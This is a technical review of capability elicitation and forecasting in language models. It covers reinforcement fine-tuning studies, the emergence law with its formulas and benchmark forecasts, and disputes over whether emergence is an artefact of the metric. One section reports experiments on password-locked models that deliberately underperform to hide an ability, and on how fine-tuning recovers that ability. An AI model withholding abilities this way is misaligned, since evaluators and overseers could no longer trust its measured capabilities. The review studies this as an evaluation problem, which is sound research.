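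Results from 2026 are also mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model solved these problems in 23.5% of attempts on average, and it solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training came from learning the answer format, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised Qwen3-14B's pass rate by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop equals one problem in 30, so on its own it is weak evidence that the model lost any ability.

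Models that use tools may behave differently, because each step can depend on what the last one found. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B a search tool and questions that needed two searches, where the second depended on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 of 100 questions, and the version with reinforcement fine-tuning solved 81.

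After training, the model solved five questions it had not solved before and lost one it had. Zhai and colleagues regard this as an expansion of ability, but the difference is small. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 22% of the time. On maths problems without the tool, which the training did not cover, the model gained three and lost three.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent advantage. On four sets of multi-step tasks, including programming and database queries, the trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew.

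Zhu and colleagues then looked for the cause by giving Qwen3-4B and its trained version the same half-finished tasks. The trained version chose the better next step in only 46.8% of cases in programming and 42.8% in a simple navigation game. When the researchers inserted a mistake first, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The training had mainly improved the model's recovery from errors. The original model might plausibly have taken any one of the trained model's actions, but it was very unlikely to produce the whole sequence. When the researchers allowed only a few steps per task, the trained model's advantage shrank, and on some tasks the original did better.

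The evidence suggests that gains on familiar maths and programming problems that a model answers in one go come mainly from abilities the model already had. Reinforcement fine-tuning can also extend what a model can do, most clearly when the task is slightly too hard for it at present. Nearly all of these experiments used models with 32 billion weights or fewer, so the findings are less certain for the largest models.

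### Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities

None of these comparisons includes an independent record of what the original model could do. Researchers can create one by hiding a known ability. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the models without the password and checked whether the full ability came back.

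A few good worked examples were often enough to restore a hidden ability, and fine-tuning on one hidden ability could also bring back others. When the researchers had no worked examples and could only score the model's attempts, reinforcement fine-tuning still often worked, though less dependably. Later experiments hid abilities in ways that were harder to undo. Prompting was less effective in these experiments, and fine-tuning generally recovered the abilities better.

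These experiments support using small training sets to test for an ability, since a little fine-tuning will often reveal one that is present. But a quick gain doesn't always come from a hidden ability, because a model may also learn an easy task quickly. A model that has learned to withhold an ability is also a special case, because it had the complete skill shortly before the researchers hid it. An ordinary model that succeeds 5% of the time may have only parts of the skill.

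### When fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability

Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out an ability that a model has. In well-known chess experiments with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the results depended on whether the training data presented games as an ordinary written record of the moves or as a conversation in which the two sides took turns. The two formats contained much the same information, but training on one revealed playing strength that training on the other did not. If an evaluator tries only one format, someone else may later get much better results from the same model.

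Training on worked examples can also hurt performance. Zhai and colleagues trained another version of their search model on expert solutions to the same 200 problems they had used for reinforcement learning. This version solved 73 of 100 test questions that needed two dependent searches, while the original model solved 77. That drop could be chance, but the difference between the two trained versions is less likely to be. The version trained by reinforcement learning could solve nine questions that the version trained on expert solutions could not, and the reverse was true of only one question. A split that uneven would occur about 2% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Training a model to copy an expert's approach may discourage it from using approaches that work better for it.

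Testing the parts of a task separately can miss abilities that a model shows on the whole task. Some of the models in Qu's experiments had seen the second operation only as part of longer puzzles. After 300 such examples, they solved a few complete puzzles that required the operation, but they almost always failed when asked to perform it alone.

A small gain is weaker evidence than a large one. A large gain on unseen tasks, with controls for format and memorisation in place, shows that the model can reach the higher pass rate. A small gain may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the layout, the examples or the number of steps allowed did not suit it. The software team should therefore vary these as well as the training settings.

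### What each explanation means for a forecast

If the gain comes from existing ability, the next general model may be close to doing the task without special training. The current model already produces correct translations of the program, so the next one only has to produce them more often. General improvements in following instructions, checking work and recovering from errors could be enough. This is an inference, because the experiments above compared versions of the same model and did not test a later generation on the task.

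If fine-tuning taught the ability, the team knows that a similar model can learn it from those examples, but a later general model may never see examples like them. Zhang and colleagues studied a related case by varying how often a new type of setting for arithmetic problems appeared in the pretraining data. Later reinforcement fine-tuning helped the models apply their arithmetic skills in that setting, even on the hardest problems, when the setting made up 1% of the data, but not when it made up 0.1% or none. The amount of a rare programming language in the next model's pretraining data could therefore matter as much as the model's size.

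Many tasks will fall between these cases: the model can do each part but seldom puts the parts together. Qu suggests measuring both how well the model does the parts and how often it completes the whole task, but did not establish that measuring the parts improves predictions. Snell and colleagues do not settle why fine-tuning shifts the emergence point, so a forecast based on that shift does not identify the cause of the gain.

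The software team can gather some evidence of its own by making many attempts at each test program with the original model before training. After training, it can check whether the original model ever correctly translated the programs that now pass regularly. If the original model translated most of them at least once, the training probably brought out existing ability. With 64 attempts, the team would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one success on a program with a pass rate of 5%, but only a 47% chance if the pass rate were 1%. Raising that 47% to 95% would take about 300 attempts at each program, which is practical because the tests are automatic.

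## The emergence law: predicting where prompted models begin to succeed

For tasks on which every available model scores at chance, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, then extrapolated the results down to the handful of examples in a prompt. They call the fitted formula an emergence law and use it to estimate the emergence point, where prompted models begin to succeed.

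### Fine-tuning moves the emergence point

Snell and colleagues compared models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights from an open family called OpenLLaMA V1. They tested checkpoints, which are copies saved during pretraining, on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU and the school maths problems in GSM8K. They ran these tests first with few-shot prompts and then after supervised fine-tuning.

With both prompting and fine-tuning, scores stayed near chance at high losses and began to rise once the loss was low enough. After fine-tuning, the rise began at a higher loss, so weaker models started to succeed. Fine-tuning on more examples moved the emergence point to an even higher loss.

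Models of different sizes perform about equally well at the same loss, so a researcher can use several checkpoints from one pretraining run in place of a series of separately pretrained models.

Better prompting did not shift the emergence point as fine-tuning did. On MMLU, increasing the number of solved examples in the prompt from none to five barely moved it. Prefix tuning, which trains extra input for the model but leaves its weights unchanged, did not have the same effect as fine-tuning either, although it did help models that were already above chance. LoRA, which makes only a restricted change to the weights, moved the emergence point about as far as full fine-tuning, even in its most restricted form. Snell and colleagues did not test prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, which might have a larger effect.

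If such a small change to the weights is enough, the model may already have had most of what it needed for the task. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites similar evidence from studies of models' internals, in which fine-tuning mainly strengthened existing mechanisms. But this is not proof, and fine-tuning might also speed up a change that pretraining would have produced later.

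### The formulas

For a fixed amount of fine-tuning data, the law describes performance as a flat line followed by a straight slope:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

- L is the model's pretraining loss.
- E is the emergence point.
- B is the performance of models that have not reached the emergence point, which is roughly chance.
- A is the gain in performance for each nat of loss below E.

The term max(E − L, 0) equals E − L when the loss L is below the emergence point E, and zero otherwise. Real scores change less abruptly around this point, but the sharp corner in the formula gives E an exact value.

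A second formula describes how the emergence point moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

k sets the size of the effect and a sets its shape. C is the emergence point for a single example, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Each doubling of the data moves the emergence point by the same amount if a is 1, and by a little more than the last doubling if a is larger than 1.

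Putting E(D) in place of E gives the full emergence law:

performance = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

Snell and colleagues forecast the emergence point for prompting by setting D to the number of solved examples in the few-shot prompt. This treats prompting with five examples as if it were fine-tuning on five examples. The two are not really the same, so this assumption needs testing against real results.

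They also tried adding an optional term, Δ, to the performance of fine-tuned models only. Fine-tuned models often score slightly above prompted ones even before the emergence point, probably because they have learned how often each answer is correct. With Δ in the formula, the fit can include weak models' few-shot results, which are all near chance but show that emergence has not yet happened at those losses.

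### Fitting the law to data

Researchers can't observe an emergence point directly, only scores, each from one checkpoint fine-tuned on one amount of data. Snell and colleagues therefore fitted A, B, k, a and C together, choosing the values that minimized the squared error across all the scores.

Each result's weight is inversely proportional to the amount of fine-tuning data. A score from 200 examples counts ten times as much as one from 2,000 because it is closer to the few-shot case. But if the set is so small that even the best checkpoint stays at chance after fine-tuning, the result gives little evidence of where the emergence point is. The smallest useful sets often had a few hundred examples.

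The researchers fine-tuned between six and nine checkpoints for each task, training each one on the full data and on two random samples of every smaller size. This took 78 fine-tuning runs for MMLU and 189 for CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, not counting the runs used to choose training settings. A team using the law should plan for far more than one or two runs.

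To estimate the uncertainty, Snell and colleagues drew 100,000 sets of parameter values, favouring those that fitted the data well, and calculated the few-shot emergence point from each. The forecast range is the middle 90% of these points. The sampling was very unstable until they adjusted a setting that controls how far samples can stray from the best fit, so the width of the range depends partly on that choice. They also refitted the law to 1,000 resampled versions of the data, which generally gave similar ranges.

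### A worked example

Suppose the software team also wants to translate whole systems of linked programs, and its prompted model never succeeds. The team fine-tunes several checkpoints and fits the law. The numbers here are invented: k = 0.03, a = 1.2 and C = 1.70, with natural logarithms. The emergence points for 1,000 examples and for 5 are:

E(1,000) = 0.03 × 6.91^1.2 + 1.70 ≈ 2.01

E(5) = 0.03 × 1.61^1.2 + 1.70 ≈ 1.75

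The team's best model has a loss of 1.90. This is below 2.01, so the model begins to succeed after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. It still fails with five examples in a prompt, because prompting starts to work only when the loss falls below 1.75. A later model would need a loss about 0.15 nats lower to reach that point.

With 100 examples, the emergence point would be 1.89, slightly below the model's loss, so the fine-tuned model would still be at chance. The model would need about 130 examples to reach the emergence point. A team that stopped at 100 would see no gain and might conclude that the model was far from being able to do the task.

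Suppose also that B is 0 and A is 2, so each 0.01 nats of loss below the emergence point adds 2 percentage points to the pass rate. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the current model would have a pass rate of about 21%. A later model with a loss of 1.70 would have a pass rate of about 11% with a five-example prompt.

### Predictions for four benchmarks

Snell and colleagues tested the law on benchmarks where larger models had already succeeded. They fitted it using only checkpoints with 3 billion weights, whose few-shot scores were all close to chance, and used it to predict the emergence point for prompted models. They then compared the prediction with the few-shot results of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. The two larger models had passed the emergence point on every benchmark by the end of their training.

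Besides MMLU, GSM8K and CoLA, the test included CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The researchers counted a prediction as successful if the best estimate was within 0.1 nats of the actual emergence point.

| Benchmark | Predicted emergence point | 90% range | Actual emergence point | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 1.984 | 0.022 |
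| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 1.814 | 0.041 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.827 | 0.003 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 1.833 | 0.064 |

All four predictions met the target, with errors well inside the limit. The target is fairly generous, though. Meta's Llama 2 model with 34 billion weights had a loss 0.1 nats below the version with 13 billion. Meta trained both on the same amount of text, so that difference corresponds to roughly 2.6 times the compute. The comparison is only approximate because Meta trained Llama 2 on different text from the models in these predictions.

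The direction of an error also matters to a safety team. Prompted models began to succeed on MMLU slightly later than predicted, at a lower loss, but on CoLA they began sooner, at a loss above the 90% range. An error like the one on CoLA is more serious, because a weaker model than expected would have the ability.

The actual emergence point also fell outside the range on MMLU, though only by 0.011 nats, and the actual points are estimates too. If each range had a 90% chance of containing the actual point, two or more misses in four would occur only about 5% of the time. Four benchmarks are too few to establish whether the ranges are too narrow, but a forecaster should assume that the true uncertainty is wider than the calculated range.

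GSM8K was also a slightly easier test than the others because three of the checkpoints used for fitting had technically passed the actual emergence point. Their scores were below 3%, close to chance, so nobody could have known this at the time.

### How far ahead the predictions reached

To find out how early the method would have worked, Snell and colleagues removed the most advanced checkpoints one by one and fitted the law again. The table gives the error of each prediction in nats.

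| Checkpoints removed | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.985 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.664 | 0.616 | 2.217 |
| 4 | 0.044 | 2.308 | 0.581 | 1.039 |

The method's reach is the compute needed to train the first model past the emergence point, divided by the compute used to train the most advanced checkpoint in the earliest successful fit. The predictions reached 4.3 times ahead on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

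The figure for GSM8K depends on an isolated success, because the prediction failed with three checkpoints removed and succeeded with four. Snell and colleagues attribute the failure to noise, since the error of 0.110 was only just over the limit. But the failed prediction was also the first for GSM8K that used no checkpoint past the actual emergence point.

A stricter count would stop at the last success before the failure. That success came with two checkpoints removed, when the best remaining checkpoint had trained on 629 billion tokens, compared with 210 billion for the isolated success. This would reduce how far ahead the method can forecast on GSM8K from 3.9 to about 1.3 times the compute of the best remaining checkpoint.

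Some predictions were wrong by more than 2 nats. That is larger than the actual emergence point, so they must have been either negative losses or losses above 4 nats, and a forecaster would reject them at once. Smaller errors are harder to notice. With two checkpoints removed on CommonsenseQA, the best estimate was wrong by 0.102 nats and 90% of the samples were wrong by between 0.098 and 0.104, so the calculated range was very narrow but did not contain the actual emergence point.

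### Which parts of the method matter

Snell and colleagues varied parts of the method to see how much each mattered. Predictions were generally worse when the formula used D instead of log D. Leaving out Δ made little difference. It also made little difference whether they counted a prompt as equivalent to the number of examples it contained or up to ten times that number.

That last result would not hold for every fit. In the software team's invented example, using 50 examples instead of 5 moves the predicted emergence point from 1.75 to 1.85. A larger value of a would make the curve flatter at small amounts of data, so the choice between 5 and 50 examples would matter less. The team should try several values with its own fit.

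The choice of fine-tuning data had larger effects. Removing the two smallest amounts of data raised the prediction error on CoLA from 0.064 to 0.634 nats, and removing the three smallest raised it on CommonsenseQA from 0.003 to 0.988 nats. The predictions for GSM8K and MMLU stayed accurate without the small amounts, but the MMLU prediction was off by more than 1 nat without the two largest.

The error also depended on which examples happened to be sampled. The researchers had drawn two random samples of examples at each size. When they used only one sample for CommonsenseQA, the error was 1.557 nats with the first and 0.035 nats with the second.

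As few as three well-spaced checkpoints were sometimes enough. For GSM8K and MMLU, both sets of three that the researchers tried gave predictions within 0.1 nats. For CommonsenseQA and CoLA, only one of the two sets worked.

A forecaster can't calculate these errors in advance, because the actual emergence point is still unknown. But they can repeat the fit without one checkpoint or one random sample and see how far the prediction moves. If it moves by half a nat, the team should collect more data before relying on it. A stable prediction may still be wrong, but this test would have shown that the CommonsenseQA fit was weak, since removing a single checkpoint changed its prediction by about 1 nat.

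### Comparing pretraining data

A developer could also use the law to choose between two sets of pretraining text before paying to train a large model on either. Snell and colleagues tried this on MMLU with OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, two model families that are similar in design, but V2 was trained on a different mixture of text that included more code.

To make the losses comparable, the researchers measured both families on C4, a public collection of web text. Using only the checkpoints with 3 billion weights, they predicted emergence at 2.311 nats for V2 and 2.254 for V1. The actual points were 2.318 and 2.226. As predicted, V2 began to succeed at a higher loss, which suggests that its training text was better for this task.

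This was a single comparison, and V2 also used a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that the choice of tokenizer affects the loss, so some of the difference between V1 and V2 may come from how they split text. A developer would also need to know how much compute each family takes to reach its emergence point, because a higher loss on one kind of text does not always take less compute to reach than a lower loss on another.

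Reports of an emergence point should always name the text used to measure the loss, because the value depends on that text. For OpenLLaMA V1 on MMLU, the actual point is 1.814 nats on the model's own training text and 2.226 on C4.

### Is emergence an artefact of the metric?

The emergence law assumes that performance really stays at chance before it starts to rise. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many apparent jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

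Accuracy can rise sharply while a score that counts errors improves steadily. For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, raising the chance of getting each digit right from 50% to 70% to 90% raises the chance of getting all five right from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy appeared to jump with size, while a score based on the number of wrong tokens improved smoothly. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest models performed above chance. They also examined published claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

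They even produced artificial jumps in image-recognition models by counting a success only when the model classified several images correctly in a row. They claim that some reported cases of emergence were artefacts, not that emergence never happens.

Du and colleagues looked for cases that a change of metric would not explain. They trained models with between 300 million and 32 billion weights on the same text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese benchmarks), performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats. The threshold remained when they scored the two multiple-choice exams among these four with two smoother metrics.

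One of those metrics was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. The score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues showed that this did not necessarily mean the model knew more. On four-option questions where each option is correct equally often, a model can halve its average score without using the question at all, by switching from always putting 100% on the first option (1.5) to giving every option 25% (0.75).

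They suspect that the same effect explains the smooth Brier scores in the 2023 paper. They calculate that, on the four tasks shown there, only the largest model did better than it would have by giving every answer equal probability. The calculation relies on a guess about how the earlier researchers scaled the score.

The definition of a jump is also open to dispute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for emergence. The measure divides the total improvement by the typical improvement between one model and the next, and a result above 100 counts as emergent. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

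Some of the same researchers later found that smooth metrics do not always make performance predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they measured the correct answer's probability relative to the other options, the correlation was strong for only about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made almost no further difference, but switching to accuracy weakened the correlation again.

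A model can give the correct answer more probability without becoming more accurate, because wrong answers can become more probable too. If the correct option rises from 2% to 4% while a wrong one rises from 3% to 6%, the model still picks the wrong one. To predict accuracy, a forecaster has to predict both probabilities.

Snell and colleagues still saw emergence on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they used a smooth metric, and they add that a suitable smooth metric may sometimes be hard to find. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute over emergence is partly about what counts as mastering a task.

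The evidence suggests that only some jumps are artefacts. Before fitting an emergence law, the software team can check its own case by making many more attempts, in case the pass rate is low rather than zero, and by recording a smoother score, such as the share of tests passed. If either the pass rate or the smoother score is already rising across models, the team can extend that trend. It should not rely on the smoother score alone, because in Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiments partial credit rose long before the pass rate did.

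### Where the law applies

A model at the emergence point is only beginning to succeed at the task and may still be far from reliable. In the software team's example, extending the straight line would put a 95% pass rate at a loss of about 1.28, but the law gives little reason to trust that figure. Snell and colleagues chose a straight line because it marks the starting point clearly, and they note that earlier work found that a curve described well how performance changes with loss.

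The method also requires several models that can be fine-tuned and whose losses on the same text are known. Checkpoints from a single pretraining run are the most convenient source. Companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide its checkpoints or its loss, so the software team could use the law only with an open family of models. The developer of a commercial model is in a much better position to make the forecast.

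The four-benchmark test was retrospective, since the results for larger models already existed. The researchers also used the same four benchmarks to compare versions of the formula. A forecast made before the results exist would be stronger evidence. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* went further by fixing its rule for predicting the timing of emergence in advance. The rule gave ranges that contained the actual timing in all five runs of a new training set-up. Those runs also used small models, and the rule works only for abilities with a known warning sign inside the model.

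The OpenLLaMA checkpoints within each family differed mainly in size and the amount of text they were trained on. Snell and colleagues warn that the law may not hold for models with a different architecture or for models trained by distillation, which means learning from another model's output. The same concern applies to models that gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining, because this can improve performance on a task without lowering pretraining loss, the law's only measure of progress.

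Tasks that combine many skills may also be a problem, since fine-tuning on a limited set of examples may not teach a model to put the skills together. The four benchmarks consist of short questions, so they are a poor guide to how well the law works on such tasks. Researchers have begun to test it on harder ones. Snell and colleagues made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, and *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* extends the law to repairs in real software.

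## Tests on harder tasks and across model generations

Researchers have applied the emergence law to two harder tasks, competition programming and repairing real software. Others have compared older models with newer ones after fine-tuning, which tests more directly whether gains from fine-tuning resemble gains between generations.

### A forecast for programming problems

APPS is a collection of 10,000 programming problems, half for training and half for testing. Each problem is classed as introductory, interview or competition level. A program solves a problem only if it passes every test for that problem. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), the best model after fine-tuning passed about 15% of the tests on introductory problems but solved only about 4% of those problems.

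Snell and colleagues made a forecast for APPS with Meta's open Llama 2 models. Each model had one attempt per problem and always chose the most probable next token. The models with 7 and 13 billion weights each solved 0.04% of the problems, and the 70-billion-weight model solved 0.16%. On all 5,000 test problems, that would be 2, 2 and 8 problems solved. If the largest model were no better than the others, chance would still produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time, so the prompted scores alone show no clear trend.

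The researchers then fine-tuned all three versions on different amounts of APPS training data. Fine-tuning again moved the emergence point towards weaker models. Using their fitted law, they estimated that the emergence point for prompting was about 0.15 nats below the loss of the largest version. Based on the relationship between size and loss in the Llama 2 family, a model would need about 325 billion weights to reach that point, with a 90% range of 250 to 500 billion.

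A model that size would need about 4.6 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 if Meta trained it on the same amount of text, with a range of 3.6 to 7.1 times. The longest successful forecast on the four earlier benchmarks was for a model with 4.3 times the compute, so the APPS forecast reached slightly further ahead than any that had succeeded.

It also relied on only three models, which had not always been enough in the earlier tests, so the uncertainty range should probably be wider than 250 to 500 billion.

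Even if the forecast was right, a Llama 2 model with 325 billion weights would only have begun to solve the problems and would still have failed nearly all of them.

### Later Llama models on APPS

Snell and colleagues published their forecast in November 2024, after Meta had released a Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That model is larger than the predicted 325 billion weights, but the forecast assumed that Meta would train a bigger model on the Llama 2 data, which reportedly was not optimised for code. Meta never released such a model, so nobody can check the forecast.

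Models from the two families also can't be compared by number of weights alone. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model performed about as well as the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model. The two took similar amounts of pretraining compute because Meta trained the smaller one on much more text.

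Changing the training data can have a large effect even when model size stays the same. Code Llama is a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on code. Meta did not fine-tune it on the APPS training set, according to *Code Llama* (2023). The table compares its pass rates with those of Llama 2 and some earlier models, using one attempt per problem.

| Model | Introductory | Interview | All problems |
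|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 12 billion weights | 4.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| CodeT5, 0.77 billion, fine-tuned on APPS | 6.6% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| code-davinci-002, a later OpenAI code model | 29.3% | 6.4% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | not reported | not reported | 0.16% |
| Code Llama, 70 billion | 22.6% | 5.5% | at least 7.8% |

The Code Llama scores come from *The Larger the Better?* (2024), and the scores for the first three models come from *CodeChain* (2023). The last figure for Code Llama is a minimum calculated from the two easier levels, which make up four-fifths of the test problems.

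Prompts and sampling settings differed between studies, so small differences in the table mean little. But the gap between 0.16% and 7.8% is about 4.0 in log-odds, too large for those settings to explain. Extra training on code took a model of the same size well past the emergence point. Codex had also done better than Llama 2 with about a sixth as many weights.

With 32 attempts per problem, Code Llama solved 58.5% of the introductory problems and 26.6% of the interview problems. With a single attempt, the model therefore failed many problems that it could sometimes solve.

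Results for the general Llama 3 models are harder to compare with the forecast. On MBPP, an easier set of short Python problems, *The Larger the Better?* reports a pass rate of 61.2% for the Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights and 57.3% for Code Llama of the same size. Llama 3 had therefore probably also passed the emergence point on APPS, though MBPP is only indirect evidence.

*When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including a small Llama 3.1 model, on 400 of the easier APPS problems. The models passed 33.5% of the tests on average. That is not a pass rate for complete programs, and the average is weak evidence of how well the Llama model did.

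By 2026, many models could solve programming problems of this general kind. In *PerfArena* (2026), single-attempt pass rates on a set of problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, ranged from 88.5% to 99.7%. But developers had changed their data and training methods as well as their compute, so this progress does not show whether 0.15 nats was the right distance for Llama 2.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data, even when they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. This supports using an emergence law across some changes in model design, and it helps explain why the pretraining data must stay the same. A developer who changes the data should fit the law again to small models trained on the new text.

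### Repairs to real software

SWE-bench tests longer programming tasks, in which a model gets a real problem report from a public software project and has to change the project's code so that a set of tests passes. *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* applied the emergence-law method to this benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B (8 and 14 billion weights).

Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 5% to as much as 44%, a gain of about 2.7 in log-odds. The fitted curves matched the scores closely, with R-squared values (the share of the variation in the scores that a curve accounts for) of 0.95 for Llama and 0.99 for Qwen.

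The abstract presents this as a way to predict how larger models will perform, but it gives no result for a larger model left out of the fit. The R-squared values therefore measure how well the formula describes scores the researchers already had, and they are not evidence of a successful forecast.

A close fit can even leave the forecast undetermined. Suppose the software team from the earlier sections had fine-tuned only its best model, which has a loss of 1.90, on its task of translating whole systems. Both of these invented versions of the emergence law, with the exponent a set to 1.2, would give the same pass rate at every amount of fine-tuning data:

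| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| A, the gain per nat | 2 | 1 |
| k, the size of the shift | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| C, the emergence point for one example | 1.70 | 1.50 |
| Predicted emergence point with five examples | 1.75 | 1.61 |
| Further fall in loss needed | 0.15 nats | 0.29 nats |

The two versions fit the data equally well, but the second requires twice the improvement in pretraining. With a single model, the team can't tell whether fine-tuning moved the emergence point far or each nat of loss reduction improves performance a lot. Testing another checkpoint with a different loss would distinguish the two. The SWE-bench study fits Llama and Qwen separately. If each fit used only one checkpoint, its predicted emergence point would be ambiguous in the same way, even with a high R-squared.

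The models' 5% pass rate without fine-tuning also suggests that they were already past the emergence point. If so, the experiment is more relevant to how a low pass rate grows than to when success first appears.

Pretraining loss may also be a poor measure of progress on SWE-bench. *HE-SNR*, a study of the training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, reports that perplexity, which rises and falls with loss, correlates only weakly with performance on the benchmark. If that holds for the models in a forecast, even a good estimate of the next model's loss would not give a good estimate of its pass rate.

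SWE-bench also has well-known faults. Its problems and their solutions come from public code, so a model may have seen the answers in pretraining. Some tests reject correct repairs, which lowers the highest score a model can reach legitimately. Fine-tuning on the same projects could also teach a model details that would not help it on other projects.

*MindForge*, a 2026 study of fine-tuning for software work, avoided that last problem on its main benchmark, ProgramBench, by taking its training tasks from separate projects. Fine-tuning raised the average share of tests passed by Qwen3.6-27B from 38.0% to 49.5%, about the level of much larger models. The model also improved on seven other benchmarks that the training had not covered. It gained 31 percentage points on one of these, which tests translating programs from C to Rust, but only 5 on another, SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of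 SWE-bench.

Here a fine-tuned small model performed like a larger one, which is the kind of match a forecaster hopes for. But the result doesn't test whether fine-tuning can predict a later generation, because the larger models already existed and the training examples came from another model, GLM-5.2.

### Why newer models beat older ones

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared generations directly, using 56 base models (models without later training to follow instructions) with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers' technical reports began to describe pretraining practices that might prepare a model for common benchmarks.

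Some developers had added instructions and answers to the pretraining text, or rewritten part of it as questions and answers. Others, including Meta with Llama 3, had chosen their data mixture by checking which mixtures improved benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call all of this "training on the test task". It differs from cheating because it does not require training on the actual test questions.

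Newer models often have more compute, so the researchers needed to separate that advantage from the effect of preparation. They fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = α × max(log C − e, 0) + θ × N + r

- C is the pretraining compute, estimated as 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens.
- e is the emergence point, here on a scale of log compute.
- α is the gain in accuracy per unit of log compute beyond that point.
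- N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones.
- θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing.

The researchers estimated θ for the knowledge test MMLU and the school maths problems in GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model in the same way and estimated θ again. The fine-tuning used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems from two other collections for GSM8K.

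A further experiment fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with copies that had not been fine-tuned. All leads in the table are measured in percentage points at equal pretraining compute.

| Comparison | Lead on MMLU | Lead on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, without fine-tuning | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer models over older ones, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned older models over untouched copies | 8.6 | 22.3 |
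| The same two groups, after equal further fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Fine-tuning the older models recreated the lead of the newer ones almost exactly. After equal fine-tuning, only small leads remained, and they were not statistically significant. The recreated lead was slightly larger than the real one. The researchers expected this because every older model in that experiment received the training, while some newer models may not have.

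Moving the cut-off date by a few months made no important difference to the result. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also report similar findings on five harder benchmarks and for 36 models with instruction or chat training.

#### Preparation or memorised answers?

Newer models might instead have memorised leaked test questions. To check this, the researchers used two other benchmarks. ARC Challenge contains school science questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense. In the usual form of these benchmarks, researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, without listing the options for the model. Newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark in this form.

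The researchers then rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, listing all four options and asking the model to pick one. In this format, newer models led older ones by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Leaked answers seem an unlikely explanation, because the questions were the same in both forms. Fine-tuning every model on the MMLU training material reduced the leads to about 1 point, even though that material was not written for either benchmark.

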